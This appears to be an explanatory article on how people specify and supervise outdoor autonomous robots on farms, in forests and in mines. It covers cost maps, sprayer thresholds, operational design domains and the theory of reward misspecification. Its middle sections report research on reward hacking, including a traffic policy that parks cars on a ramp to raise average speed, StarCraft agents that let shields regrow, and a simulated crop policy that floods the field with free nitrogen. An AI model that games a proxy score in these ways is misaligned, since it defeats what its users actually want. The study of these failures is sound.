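# Specifying and Overseeing Autonomous Robots Outdoors: Evidence from Farms, Forests and Mines

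## What field robots are and how people tell them what to do

A field robot is a machine that moves and works by itself outdoors, on ground that wasn't built for it. Examples include driverless tractors, weeding robots, orchard harvesters and the four-legged machines that survey forests. Large farms have for years used tractors that hold a straight line by satellite, but with a person in the cab to watch for trouble, and tractors with nobody in the cab are newer. A driver knows things that nobody had to write down, such as where the field really ends, whether a dark shape is a puddle or a calf, and when a tool has clogged and the last hour's work was wasted. Without a driver, somebody has to put that knowledge into the machine in advance, or the machine has to work without it.

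A robot's specification is everything people put in to tell the robot what to do and what to avoid. It covers the objective, the weights and thresholds in the software, the labels on the robot's training images, the boundaries on its map and the day's instructions.

### Five machines

Tillage, the loosening of soil before planting or after harvest, is probably the clearest case. John Deere, the American machinery maker, sells a kit that lets some of its large tractors till with nobody aboard. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), the company's Michael Porter explains that the farmer pulls into a field he has already mapped, sets how he wants it tilled, adjusts the tool and leaves. Satellite guidance steers the tractor, 16 cameras scan for obstacles, and a phone app shows progress. In spring, Porter says, a farmer could start the tractor, go home,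 sleep, and wake up to a field ready for planting. John Deere (2025) announced this version after five years of work with test customers, and has since extended it to more tillage tools (John Deere, 2026). Driverless tractors can also plant. Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, reports on Quint Pottinger of Kentucky, whose retrofitted tractor and eight-row planter now plant 2,000 acres on their own.

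The vineyard robot Thorvald is much smaller. Its lamps shine ultraviolet light on the vines, which damages the DNA of powdery mildew, a fungal disease. It works at night because sunlight triggers a repair mechanism in the fungus that can undo the damage (AgFunderNews, *Saga Robotics bets big on US vineyards with new GM*). In April 2026 its Norwegian maker, Saga Robotics (2026), announced a pilot with six of the robots on about 200 acres of vineyard in Hopland, California. The company says its robots treat around 2,500 acres across the state. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that nobody rides the Hopland robots but a person in the field controls them, so the word "autonomous" needs qualifying here.

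A spot sprayer applies herbicide only to weeds. Deere's See & Spray has cameras along its boom that trigger individual nozzles. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), it can travel at 15 miles per hour and check more than 2,500 square feet of ground each second. A person normally still drives it, so it is only partly a robot by the definition above, but it chooses where to spray automatically and far too fast for the driver to check. Other spot sprayers have no driver, such as the Norwegian AX-1 described in *Kubota backs high-precision robotic herbicide applicator* (Hill, 2026).

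The forest survey robot ANYmal walks on four legs, weighs about 50 kg and stands roughly 60 cm high. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent it through woods in Finland, Switzerland and the UK to map trees and measure their trunks, typically to within 2 cm. It could cover a hectare in under half an hour.

The driverless mine truck, which hauls rock along private roads inside a mine, is by far the heaviest of the five. It also has the most orderly surroundings, because the mine's owner lays out the roads and controls who comes in.

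### One control cycle

All these machines repeat some version of the same loop many times a minute. Mattamala and colleagues published their forest robot's loop in unusual detail, including the formula, so it makes a better teaching example than any commercial tractor.

The loop starts when the operator draws a survey area on a laptop. Software fills the area with a back-and-forth path, like a lawn mower's, made up of waypoints. The plan does not show whether the robot can cross the ground between waypoints, so the robot's sensors have to detect that. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is used with motion sensors to determine the robot's position, and software builds a height map of the nearest ground, a 4 m square divided into 10,000 cells, each 4 cm across.

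The next step is recognition. Each cell gets a traversability score based on the shape of the ground, and the researchers tailored that score to forest floors littered with branches and twigs. The Deere tractor uses images for this step. John Deere says a processor evaluates every pixel of each image and determines whether the ground is safe to drive over, in about 100 milliseconds. Such classifiers usually learn from images that people have labeled, so the labels are as much a part of the specification as typed instructions are.

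The scores then become a map of traversability costs, numbers that express how undesirable it is to drive (or walk) over each patch. The forest robot's rule is short:

cost = ground weight × (1 − traversability score) + unknown weight × unknown score

The unknown score is a fixed number for cells that have no measurement, and the user sets both weights. As an invented example, suppose both weights are 1, the unknown score is 0.5, and the software treats any cell with a cost above 0.6 as an obstacle. Open grass with a traversability of 0.9 has a cost of 0.1. A tangle of branches with a traversability of 0.3 has a cost of 0.7, so the robot goes around it. A hollow that the laser has not reached has a cost of 0.5 (taking the ground term as zero there), so the robot may walk in. If the user raises the unknown weight to 1.5, the hollow's cost rises to 0.75 and the software treats it as an obstacle.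 Both settings work as intended, but they accept different levels of risk on unseen ground, so somebody has to choose one before the robot goes into the wood.

The planner uses the cost map for two calculations. One steers the robot away from obstacles, and the other leads it around them toward the next waypoint. Together they produce a speed and a direction, which a separate controller turns into leg movements. If the robot can't reach a waypoint, such as one in the middle of a bush, the planner proposes a different one and the loop continues.

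On one mission in Finland, the robot walked into a bog and sank to its body. Mattamala and colleagues write that neither lidar nor vision could have anticipated such holes. The person wanted firm ground, but a score based on the shape of the surface measures flatness, so it will presumably rate a flat bog highly.

Partly for this reason, designers add a layer that does not rely on the planner. An obstacle protection system is the set of sensors and logic that slows or stops a machine before it hits something. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026), a general design for ground and flying robots, avoids having a single point of failure for safety. It supplements the map-based planner with filters that take distance readings straight from the sensors and correct the robot's path when necessary. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*,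 Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the layers on a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light. Lights and sounds warn people off, cameras or lidar detect anyone who comes closer, and bumpers and stop buttons are the last resort. Their analysis counts a person more than 7 m away as safe and a person within 3 m as at risk of injury.

Those distances are also specifications, and they can be too long or too short. A system that reacts too readily makes false stops, halting for dust or a shadow. One that reacts too little makes missed detections, failing to notice a real person, animal or obstacle. A farm can reduce the risk with an exclusion zone, an area that people must stay out of while the machine works. In the forest trials, as the final safeguard, a person followed the robot with a remote control and could override it.

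### Where the specification goes wrong

Much of the theory about badly stated objectives concerns systems that learn from a reward. A reward function scores outcomes, and the robot plans or learns to maximize that score. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so the robot tries to minimize it. In the forest robot, only the leg controller was trained with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. People designed and tuned the navigation by hand. Most commercial field machines likewise do not learn their whole behavior from a reward. Their specification errors are mainly in weights, thresholds, labels and boundaries, and these can do as much damage as a badly stated reward.

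Users of a spot sprayer, for example, set its sensitivity. The software gives each possible weed a confidence score and opens a nozzle only if the score reaches a threshold, which the sensitivity setting controls. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* explains that a low threshold (a high sensitivity) catches more weeds but uses more herbicide, while a high threshold saves herbicide but misses more weeds. Some sprayers also let the user set a margin, the distance to spray before and after each weed. On the one Washington State University (2025) tested, the margin could be set from 8 to 12 inches. The researcher expected the best sensitivity to depend on conditions in the field.

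Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray*, spent three years comparing spraying everything with spot spraying at the highest and lowest sensitivity on soybean plots in Arkansas. Spot spraying saved between $43 and $129 per hectare. At the highest sensitivity, weed density did not rise significantly. At the lowest, it rose from 867 plants per hectare to 2,870 in the second year and 11,300 in the third, because missed weeds set seed. The two settings differed in how much area they sprayed only on the first of the season's two passes over the growing crop, so the low setting saved little more than the high one. The study covered a single site, and seed may have drifted between plots, but drift is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

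This is reward misspecification in a homely form: a gap between the score a robot optimizes and what its designers or users want. A farmer who tunes a sprayer to use as little herbicide as possible this summer, and wants a clean field for years, has such a gap. (Reward hacking, in which a system gains on its score while losing on the real goal, is the version with a formal theory.)

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained on and the conditions in which it is used, such as when a weed detector trained on seedlings is used in knee-high corn. In a Kansas State trial, the leaves of taller corn hid the gap between the rows, and the sprayer fell back to spraying everything. Savings averaged $17.41 per acre in corn and $50 in soybean, though the corn field also had more weeds. This failure is fairly benign because the weeds still die, although the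 farmer loses money.

One defense is to state the places, weather, tasks and speeds for which a machine is meant to be safe. Engineers call these conditions the machine's operational design domain. Deere's tillage kit, for example, was for corn and soybean fields in the American Midwest when Porter described it in 2025. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) distinguish restrictive lists of conditions, which exclude anything they do not mention, from permissive lists, which include it. If the list omits standing water, the machine may work in a flooded field only if the list is permissive.

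The supervisor is the person responsible for watching one or more machines, usually from a distance. Supervision is sparse when that person checks only occasionally, or only when the robot sends a request. Porter's sleeping farmer is close to the extreme case. An intervention is any occasion when a person takes over, resets or frees a robot, such as by walking out to a tractor that has halted at a fallen branch and driving it past the branch.

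### Why a field is not a factory or a road

A factory robot works in a planned layout that stays the same. The developers of a kiwifruit-orchard robot reviewed the safety systems sold for driverless industrial vehicles and found them insufficient for the variability of orchards. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes their vehicle, which weighs 1.9 tonnes when loaded, travels at up to 3 m per second and has moving attachments that could crush a limb. No specific safety standard for such a machine existed at the time, so the team worked from a general one.

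Roads vary more than factories, but a car's task is only to drive. Felske and colleagues stress that a farm machine's motion is subordinate to the work it does. For example, in *Sustainable Vineyard Management with On-Field UV-C Irradiation*, a tractor towed ultraviolet lamps at a constant 0.8 m per second, 5 to 10 cm from the leaves. At half that speed each leaf would get twice the light, so a robot that slows down for a rut also increases the dose.

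Plant growth also changes the surroundings. Mattamala and colleagues tested in a plot in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, in October 2023, but could not use it again the next June because undergrowth about a meter high had closed it off. Conditions in mines change too. The mining industry's guidance on collision avoidance, which Felske and colleagues summarize, lists dust, lighting and terrain among the conditions a system must handle, and treats the limits as specific to each site.

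Communication is another difference. The forest robot's built-in WiFi was too weak for its operator to follow the mission, so the team set up a small network of relay units, usually four. A safer design lets the robot keep working when the link drops. In *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (2026), a maintenance robot computes its route once from the site's boundaries and known obstacles, then runs everything on board with no cloud service. However, this doesn't help a supervisor find out why the robot has stopped.

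Few people are around where these robots work, which is partly why the work suits robots, and those who do appear follow no lane markings or shift schedule. Adam and colleagues list field workers, untrained visitors, children and animals, and their risk model lets a person who enters the area walk in any direction. The potential harm from an encounter depends heavily on the machine. A Thorvald weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig, according to the Mendocino Voice.

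### What counts as evidence

Theory can prove that a badly stated objective must go wrong under certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold on a farm. Simulation allows thousands of repeat runs, but the simulated environment may not match the real one. *Arboreus* (2026), which introduces a simulator of northern forests, notes that the few open-source generators of virtual forests ignore the tree types, densities and seasons of the woods where the real trials will take place.

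Field trials test robots in real conditions, but with few runs. *DigiForest* (2026) reports that ANYmal averaged 102.5 m between interventions on a 152 m path in a Swiss forest plot, which the team chose for its thinner undergrowth. Mattamala and colleagues list four Swiss runs that give exactly that average, ranging from 30.3 m, with seven interventions, to 152.1 m, with none. A run without interventions is scored as the length of its path, so a longer path could have raised the average with no change in the robot. Five runs through half-meter undergrowth in England in June scored from 15.8 to 33.9 m.

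Tests on shared sets of photographs let researchers compare weed detectors fairly, but they don't measure whether a machine kills the weeds it detects. Trials over several seasons catch slow harm of the kind Avent and colleagues found, but they take so long that the product changes before they end. The detection software in their experiment changed from year to year, as it did for paying customers. Commercial fleets cover far more ground than any trial, though the public figures often come from the seller, as with Deere's statement that its customers cut their use of one class of herbicide by nearly half in 2025. Safety tests can stage encounters with people, but only those the testers anticipated. Incident records include unanticipated encounters, but usually leave out the hours of uneventful work needed to calculate a rate.

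Regulators can demand evidence that companies would not volunteer, but only if it exists. In California, where a workplace rule requires an operator at the controls, labor unions asked for safety data from the state's own farms. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, told the Mendocino Voice that existing law makes the data impossible to collect.

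## Theory and simulation: how a stated objective departs from the intended one

Simple arithmetic is enough to show how a robot's score can differ from what its owner wants. The spot sprayer is a good first example because it repeatedly makes one small decision, whether to spray a plant.

### What a missed weed costs

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a sprayer's detector gives each plant a probability p of being a weed, and suppose the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the plants scored at 0.3, 30% really are weeds. (A detector may lose accuracy in a new field, but assume for now that this one works.) Let c_m be the cost of missing a weed and c_s the cost of spraying a crop plant by mistake. On average, leaving the plant costs p·c_m and spraying it costs (1 − p)·c_s, so the sprayer should spray when

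p·c_m > (1 − p)·c_s

which is the same as saying that p must exceed c_s / (c_s + c_m). If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed weed costs nine times as much as a wrongly sprayed crop plant, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose each of 10,000 plants has a 0.3 probability of being a weed, and the farm loses 1 unit for each crop plant sprayed and 9 for each weed missed. About 3,000 of the plants are weeds, so the farm loses about 27,000 units if it sprays nothing and about 7,000 if it sprays everything. A sprayer with its threshold at 0.5 sprays nothing, so the farm loses about 20,000 units more than it had to, even though the detector's probabilities were exactly right.

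A farmer could easily choose that threshold. Suppose a missed weed takes 1 unit from this year's harvest, and its seeds take 8 more from later harvests. Anyone who counts only this year will think the two mistakes are equally harmful and choose 0.5. Leaving later harvests out of the objective has the same effect here as giving missed weeds the wrong weight.

The problem gets worse if someone replaces both costs with a simpler goal, using as little herbicide as possible. The score is then minus one point for each plant sprayed. Spraying every plant scores −10,000, while spraying none scores zero, the maximum, so the best policy by this measure is never to spray.

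A penalty for missed weeds fixes this only if it is big enough. With a penalty of m points per missed weed, spraying one of these plants costs 1 point and saves 0.3m on average, so the best policy still sprays nothing until m passes about 3.3. A designer who chose 3 would have a score that appears to balance herbicide against weeds and still rewards doing nothing. (In a real field the probabilities would vary from plant to plant, so the change would be more gradual.)

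### When raising one score lowers another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this problem. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its value J is the total reward it can expect to collect. The proxy is the reward function that the system optimizes, and the true reward is the one that captures what people want. The two are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

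J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. In the sprayer example, π sprays everything and π′ sprays nothing. The rewards are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy score lowers the true one.

A proxy can almost never meet this condition. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions partly at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) A constant reward gives a robot no reason to do anything, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is, for practical purposes, already the true reward.

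The reason is easiest to see with policies that use a weighted coin toss to choose one plan at the start and then follow it throughout. Suppose two rewards agree on the best plan and on the worst. On each reward, any other policy is then worth as much as some mixture of those two plans. Suppose one policy matches a mixture with 60% of the best plan on the true reward, but a mixture with only 40% on the proxy. Switching from that policy to a 50% mixture raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such conflicts are impossible only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically. The same result holds for ordinary policies, which choose afresh at each step, but the proof is harder.

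Restricting the set of policies changes this only if the restriction is severe. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small variations in every direction. Restricting the set to a finite list does help. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any true reward, some useful proxy is unhackable on the list without being equivalent to that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small technical condition that their theorem needs. The result is relevant to real machines, since a sprayer with five sensitivity settings has a finite list of policies.

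But even when a safe proxy exists, an engineer may not have picked it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any one thing included. A reward that counts small savings of herbicide but omits next year's weeds would fail that test, because the weeds matter more.

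Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts every badly ranked pair of policies, including pairs that no training process would ever come across. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward. It counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. This is closer to asking, as a farmer would, whether the optimized machine does worse than current practice.

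### What more capable systems do with a flawed score

Whether a system finds a harmful policy depends partly on how well it searches. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control in a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained systems on them and scored the results on the true reward. They varied the systems' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations.

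Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward, and the more capable systems often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the system's behavior changed at the same point. In one traffic simulation, the system controlled cars joining a highway full of human drivers. It was meant to shorten the average commute but was rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The many drivers on the highway then never had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

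The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and only one of those did harm. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured in the wrong place, and four of those did harm. The sample is tiny and the researchers chose the flaws themselves, so these results are weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. Still, two of the harmful proxies left out a cost, one the political cost of COVID restrictions and the other the price of treatment. As Skalse and colleagues recount, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimizing a proxy that omits some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, under certain assumptions about diminishing returns.

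Testing whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would have missed most of these failures. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in nearly every case, including cases where the true reward fell. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with a trusted policy's, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

Later work has mostly extended the problem rather than solved it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a reason why the problem grows as systems become more capable. A score compresses many qualities into one number, so different behaviors can earn the same score, and optimization pushes a system toward whichever is easiest to produce. This hypothesis is about AI models in general and isn't based on farm data, but it closely fits one of the crop results below.

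*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, researchers rewarded teams in the video game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regrew. The teams learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. A weeding contractor paid by the weed would have a similar reason to let a few go to seed. The collection shows such behavior in many kinds of system, but because it includes only surprising cases, it can't show how common the behavior is.

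### Fertilizer and water in simulated fields

In farming, the closest work to these experiments is research on crop management. Researchers use reinforcement learning to decide how much fertilizer and water to give a simulated crop, and they publish the reward function, so anyone can check what it leaves out. In *CropGym* (2021), an early example, a trained system earned more reward than standard Dutch practice in three of four test seasons.

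Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, provide the clearest test, because they trained policies on five versions of one reward for maize. The reward at harvest was

w₁ × yield − w₂ × nitrogen − w₃ × water − w₄ × nitrate leached

and on every other day it was the same without the yield. Leached nitrate is fertilizer that washes out of the soil, where it can pollute rivers and lakes. Four of the five versions set its weight to zero. One of those four also made nitrogen free. These are some of the results for a simulated field in Florida:

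| Policy | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growers' guide | 360 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Trained on profit | 200 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Trained with free nitrogen | 19,920 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Trained with a leaching penalty | 200 | 39 | 10,926 |

The free-nitrogen policy applied 55 times as much fertilizer as the guide recommends, for almost the same yield. Its total equals more than 120 days at the largest available dose, 160 kg per hectare a day. Under the free-nitrogen reward, this policy scored 1,598, while the policy trained with a leaching penalty would have scored 1,575 with a hundredth of the nitrogen. Compressing the results into a single score therefore hid most of the difference in fertilizer use.

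Exploitation did happen here, although only in simulation and at a price the researchers chose as an extreme case. The result is also, as they present it, a sign that their method adapts to different goals.

The reward in the profit row also ignored leaching, yet its policy leached slightly less than the one trained to avoid it, because wasted fertilizer cost money. If the reward with the leaching penalty is treated as the true one and the growers' guide as the reference policy, the guide scores 338, the profit policy 1,673 and the free-nitrogen policy about −49,000. Leaving out leaching was therefore harmless while nitrogen had a price, but led to a far worse score than the guide's when nitrogen was free. A farm with a subsidy or a large supply of free manure might also lose the protection that the price of nitrogen provides.

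Later reward functions include different terms. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) keeps the leaching term. *NDRL* (2025), on cotton, rewards yield and penalizes stress from too little water or nitrogen, whereas earlier work penalized water and fertilizer use directly. In *A Semi-Centralized Multi-Agent RL Framework for Efficient Irrigation Scheduling*, Agyeman, Decardi-Nelson and colleagues (2024) highlight a 4.0% saving in water and a 6.3% gain in water-use efficiency, neither of which measures soil condition.

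The reward that Tao and colleagues used has no term for soil damage or for weeds that set seed. It also stops at harvest, so harm that appears the following spring cannot lower the score. They did not measure either kind of harm, so these gaps could be exploited, but the study does not show that they were. Evidence that missed weeds build up in a real field comes instead from the Arkansas trial by Avent and colleagues.

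Penalizing a side effect in the reward doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid it. In *WOFOSTGym*, Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) trained policies to grow potatoes, with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever fertilizer ran off the field. Policies that could observe both the rainfall and the fertilizer on the soil avoided runoff better than the others, but even they caused some days of runoff, on average, over 15 simulated seasons.

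Training can also produce a policy that does nothing, as the least-herbicide sprayer does, but for a different reason. When Tao and colleagues limited their systems to information that a farmer could easily get, every policy they trained by reinforcement learning ended up applying no fertilizer or water. Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, saw something similar when they trained language models, the technology behind chatbots, in three crop simulators. If the models answered without reasoning first, training often stalled near zero inputs wherever inputs carried a cost, though a single pair of runs with a different model did not show this. Doing nothing is the best policy under the sprayer's score, but these crop systems could have earned much more by acting, so their reward wasn't at fault in the same way. The cost of each input was probably easier to learn from than a yield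 that came months later, but a farmer looking at an idle machine couldn't tell whether it had this problem or the sprayer's.

Gui and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They trained a model on yield alone, then asked it in words to pursue profit, careful use of water or careful use of nutrients. When it reasoned first, it beat the untrained model on all three. Another option is to copy a good policy instead of optimizing a score (robots can also learn from people's driving which driving choices to penalize). Tao and colleagues got around their zero-input problem by training a system to imitate the policies that had full information, and it matched them almost exactly. Solow and colleagues had mixed results with imitation. The expert they copied never exceeded its fertilizer and water limits, but all three imitators sometimes did.

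All these policies learned in simulators, because real seasons are too long and real mistakes kill crops. Errors can therefore come from the simulator as well as the stated objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to simulator errors. A simulator is exploitable if one policy beats another in the simulator but loses to it in reality. Over any broad set of policies, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks them all as reality does or scores them all equally. Here, even a finite list of policies gives no general guarantee against exploitability.

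Short planning horizons do limit the damage. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most δ. The simulator and reality will then never rank two policies in opposite orders, with both gaps larger than ε, as long as the effective number of steps that the planner looks ahead is no more than

H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

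With an error of 1%, looking 11 steps ahead keeps such reversals within 1 point out of a possible 11, but looking 100 steps ahead allows reversals of nearly 50 points out of a possible 100. Tao and colleagues planned with an effective horizon of 100 daily steps. These figures are worst cases, and a good crop simulator may do far better, but the formula provides only a weak guarantee for planning a whole season in a simulator.

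### Does this apply to machines with fixed rules?

None of these experiments took place on a farm, so an engineer who builds tractors might reasonably doubt their relevance. The theorems cover idealized problems with a finite number of states. Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards on purpose, and four of the nine did no harm. Tao and colleagues got their most alarming number only when fertilizer was free. A driverless tractor mostly follows rules that people set by hand, and does one narrow job. It isn't searching for new ways to improve its score, so it won't discover that parking on a ramp would do so.

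Much of this is right. If more capable optimizers tend to do more damage with a flawed score, then machines that barely optimize should do less damage. Fixed rules are also a remedy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimization. A hard cap of 250 kg of nitrogen per hectare would have ruled out the 19,920 kg policy under any reward.

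I think the objection wrongly assumes that the machine has to do the searching, when a person can do it too. The definition of hackability applies to pairs of policies, regardless of who or what moves from one to the other. A farmer who turns down a sprayer's sensitivity because the herbicide bill falls is optimizing a proxy by hand. In the Arkansas soybean trial, the lowest setting saved slightly more herbicide than the highest but left far more weeds, so the two settings are a hackable pair on a commercial machine with a narrow task.

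Fixed rules may not remain the norm. Gui and colleagues are already training language models to make fertilizer and irrigation decisions, but they warn against using the released policies to schedule inputs or planting without review by local agronomists and field validation.

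## Field trials: telling robots where to drive

A route takes only minutes to test, unlike a season-long crop policy, so researchers have tried several ways of specifying routes on real ground. Most of these trials used all-terrain vehicles on trails, grassland and hillsides, not farm machines among crops, which matters for some of the results below.

### From a cost map to a path

A planner turns a traversability cost map into a path by adding up the costs along each possible route. Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022), in *How Does It Feel?*, scored each candidate path like this:

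score = sum of the costs along the path + goal weight × distance still left to the goal

To find the sequence of steering and speed commands with the lowest score, the software generates many slightly different sequences, predicts where each would take the vehicle, and blends the best ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's goal lies across a patch of grass. The straight path crosses 10 cells of grass, and a dirt track around the patch crosses 16 cells at a cost of 0.1 each, or 1.6 in total. If grass costs 0.3 per cell, the straight path costs 3.0 and the robot goes around. If grass costs 0.15, the straight path costs 1.5 and the robot drives through. Grass costs more than dirt in both cases, but the route depends on how much more, so whoever sets the costs decides how long a detour the robot will take to avoid a meter of grass.

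### Weights set by hand

The simplest hand-set rule is a height limit. The robot treats anything taller as an obstacle and everything else as equally good to drive on, so it doesn't distinguish concrete from mud or a rock from a clump of tall grass.

Engineers can do better by combining several measurements. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) built a map from slope, ruggedness, step height, vegetation and known trails, and searched exhaustively for the best weights at each site. The best weights differed so much between sites that no single set worked everywhere. With weights tuned to each site, the planned routes came within 68.4 m of routes people had driven, measured by the widest gap between the two paths, compared with 61.3 m for a learned map with no site tuning. Hand-set weights are therefore a reasonable choice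 for a farm that has somebody to retune them.

### Costs inferred from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the planning problem backward. It takes a path that a person drove and looks for costs that would make that path the best one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, repeated five steps:

1. A neural network gives each cell of a lidar map a cost.
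2. A planner works out how to reach the goal under those costs.
3. The software calculates how often that planner would visit each cell.
4. It counts how often the human driver visited each cell.
5. It adjusts the network, lowering costs where the driver went more often than the planner and raising them where the planner went more often than the driver.

The usual version assumes that drivers mostly choose low-cost paths, with the probability of a path proportional to e^(−cost). For example, a driver who can pass a spot by grass or by track might take the track nine times in ten. If the two start with equal costs, the planner chooses each half the time, so step 5 raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of the track. The adjustments stop when the cost of grass exceeds that of the track by ln 9, or about 2.2, because the planner then also takes the track 90% of the time.

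The driving determines only the difference between the two costs, so 2.2 and 0 fit it exactly as well as 12.2 and 10. More generally, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* that infinitely many cost functions can explain the same drives. The costs also don't show why the driver chose that route. The grass may have hidden stones or been a hay crop, or the driver may always go that way. The robot will apply the same 2.2 in a field where none of these reasons applies.

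Zhu and colleagues learned four cost functions from scenes 25 m square. One set of demonstrations showed ordinary driving on flat road. The others showed three ways of treating pits: avoid them, cross them only if they block the way, or cross every pit in the road. All four functions gave trees and bushes a high cost, but the cost of pits varied. The avoidance demonstrations produced a higher cost for pits than for flat road, and both sets of crossing demonstrations produced a lower one. The flat-road function's training scenes contained no pits, and the paths planned with it went straight across them.

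The real drives avoided the pits. The researchers synthesized the paths that crossed them, imagining a vehicle that could manage it, so this wasn't quite a disagreement between drivers. They also compared the results on recorded scenes, not by driving. The study does show that the method copies whatever the demonstrations favor, and can even exaggerate that preference. Somebody who crosses a pit only when it blocks the way presumably doesn't like pits, yet the function learned from that behavior rated them as better than flat road.

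Evidence from real people came in 2026. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, had 15 people drive a vehicle by remote control over a hillside near Beijing, 15 runs each. Everyone could choose between a longer, gentler route and a steep, direct one. A questionnaire classed four of the drivers as aggressive, six as neutral and five as conservative. The researchers then trained one system with an adjustable preference and tested it on drivers whose runs it had not learned from:

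| Setting | Distance from an aggressive driver's paths | Distance from a conservative driver's paths |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m |
| Neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m |
| Conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m |

The aggressive setting also left less room around obstacles, 0.18 m compared with 0.62 m. Each column comes from a single driver, so the exact differences are uncertain. But everyone drove the same hillside, so the terrain is unlikely to explain the gap. A robot trained on a farm's best driver will learn that driver's willingness to take risks as well as their skill.

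Triest and colleagues tested the method on a moving vehicle in 2023. They trained it on about an hour of human driving and sent an all-terrain vehicle around a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh. The safety driver intervened seven times with a height-based map and three or four times with learned costs, depending on a setting for risk. The team had trained 16 networks on the same drives, and their ratings differ on unfamiliar ground. The risk setting controls how those ratings are combined. If four networks rated a patch at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a neutral setting would use the average, 0.3, and a very cautious one would use 0.9. The vehicle drove around moderately tall grass on the cautious setting but through taller grass on the bold one. Triest and colleagues call the choice of setting an open problem, so a person still has to make it by hand.

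### Costs learned from the ride

Guaman Castro and colleagues based the penalty for driving over a patch of ground on how much the vehicle shook, rather than on an engineer's weights or a driver's choices of route. The penalty was the power of the vertical acceleration at frequencies from 1 to 30 Hz, and a network learned to predict it from the patch's color and height and the vehicle's speed. They chose that frequency band because it best matched three people's ratings of 220 short drives. The correlation was 0.66, so the measure reflects much of what people mean by rough ground, but not all of it.

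The short trials compared the learned cost map with a height limit. On a 400 m course, with five runs for each system, the vehicle drove straight through a patch of grass when using the height limit and generally went around it on a dirt path when using the learned costs. In one run with learned costs, the vehicle chose a different dirt path and had to cut into the grass to reach the goal, so the safety driver stopped it to prevent damage. The vehicle made similar detours on a 200 m course, with three runs for each system. At a fork in a forest trail, a second robot took the cleared branch in all three runs with learned costs. Without learned costs, it took the branch littered with logs and rocks in two of three runs.

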